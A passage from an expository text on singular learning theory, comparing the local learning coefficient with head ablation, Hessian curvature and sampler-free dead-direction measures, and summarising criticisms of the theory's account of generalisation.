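Disabling a head and measuring the rise in loss takes much less computation than estimating its LLC. Wang and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. The most informative method, replacing a head's output with its output on a different input, ranked the heads at the end of training almost exactly as the LLC did. Disabling heads also showed that one first-layer head behaved unusually for much of training, which was hardly visible in its LLC curve. The LLC better distinguished the current-token head and one of the induction heads.

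The trace of the Hessian (the total curvature) is easier to calibrate than the LLC but takes a similar amount of computation. For the language model, it showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but missed the one at 6,500. This miss isn't serious, because the independent evidence for that boundary is the weakest of the three. In the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues found that curvature statistics didn't show the clear boundaries that the LLC curve did.

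In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) propose measures that don't use a sampler. They look for dead directions in a layer's activations and gradients. A direction is dead if the Fisher information along it, a measure of how strongly the predictions respond to the weights, falls to zero as the network approaches a degenerate minimum. On one small network, the gradient measures took about 300 times less compute than an LLC estimate with 4,400 sampling steps, and the activation measure took about 130 times less.

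Shirodkar and Narayanan compared the measures with exact LLCs for 14 two-layer linear networks. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.98 in absolute value, and the sampler's was 0.98. With 14 networks, correlations this high are very unlikely to be due to chance. But multiplying the width of the middle layer by the rank of the target gave 0.99, so the test hardly distinguishes a good measure from a trivial one, as they acknowledge. They had also tuned the sampler using the exact LLCs, which nobody can do for a real network.

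Their more demanding test was to count dead directions. Their theory predicts that as a linear network approaches a degenerate minimum, one of the gradient measures falls k times as fast with k dead directions as with one. For two, three and four dead directions, the measured ratios were 2.0, 3.1 and 4.0. This supports the theory in linear networks, but counting dead directions is not the same as estimating the LLC.

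Shirodkar and Narayanan also compared 101 transformers of four widths that had grokked modular addition. Their measures changed steadily with width, while the LLC estimates stayed flat, even when they sampled nine times as much at one width. They present this as an advantage of their measures. But the flat estimates could be correct, because nobody knows the true LLCs of these transformers, and in linear networks the smallest LLC stops depending on width once the network is wide enough to represent its target. Shirodkar and Narayanan still recommend the LLC for finding plateaus during training.

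### The argument over the theory

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the function-counting study with Mingard and colleagues, argued in a 2023 LessWrong forum post that singular learning theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise. The theory describes which weights the posterior favours, given how a model turns weights into functions, but not why the resulting functions should suit real data. In the earlier one-weight model, for example, the random lookup table had a lower LLC than the identity function. Skalse's argument is a strong objection to explaining good generalisation by a low LLC. It is a weaker objection to using LLC curves to find stages, because we can check those stages without assuming that a low LLC is good.

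Dmitry Vaintrob, another forum writer, has estimated learning coefficients for modular addition and argues that we can interpret a network only at a stated level of precision, which corresponds to a temperature. If we tolerate a large rise in loss, only the network's main mechanisms matter, but rare facts and exceptions start to matter as we tolerate less. The LLC is defined in the limit where the tolerance goes to zero, but researchers sample at one moderate temperature and often report a single number. On this view, they should measure at several temperatures and treat the differences as results.

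Supporters of the theory make fairly modest claims in their papers. Hoogland and colleagues describe the link between Bayesian learning and ordinary training as an analogy that guided their method, and say researchers still need to understand the general connection. Elliott and colleagues use the posterior as an idealised model, derive predictions from it and test them on trained agents. Their approach is a reasonable reply to the objection that SGD is not a Bayesian sampler, since a simplified model can be useful if its predictions hold.

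By that standard, failed predictions must count too. The usual Bayesian transition lowers the loss and raises the LLC, which fits the early stages of training and the transitions in the grid, but not the long fall in the regression model's LLC. The posterior can prefer a solution with the same loss and a lower LLC, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no full theoretical account of such stages.
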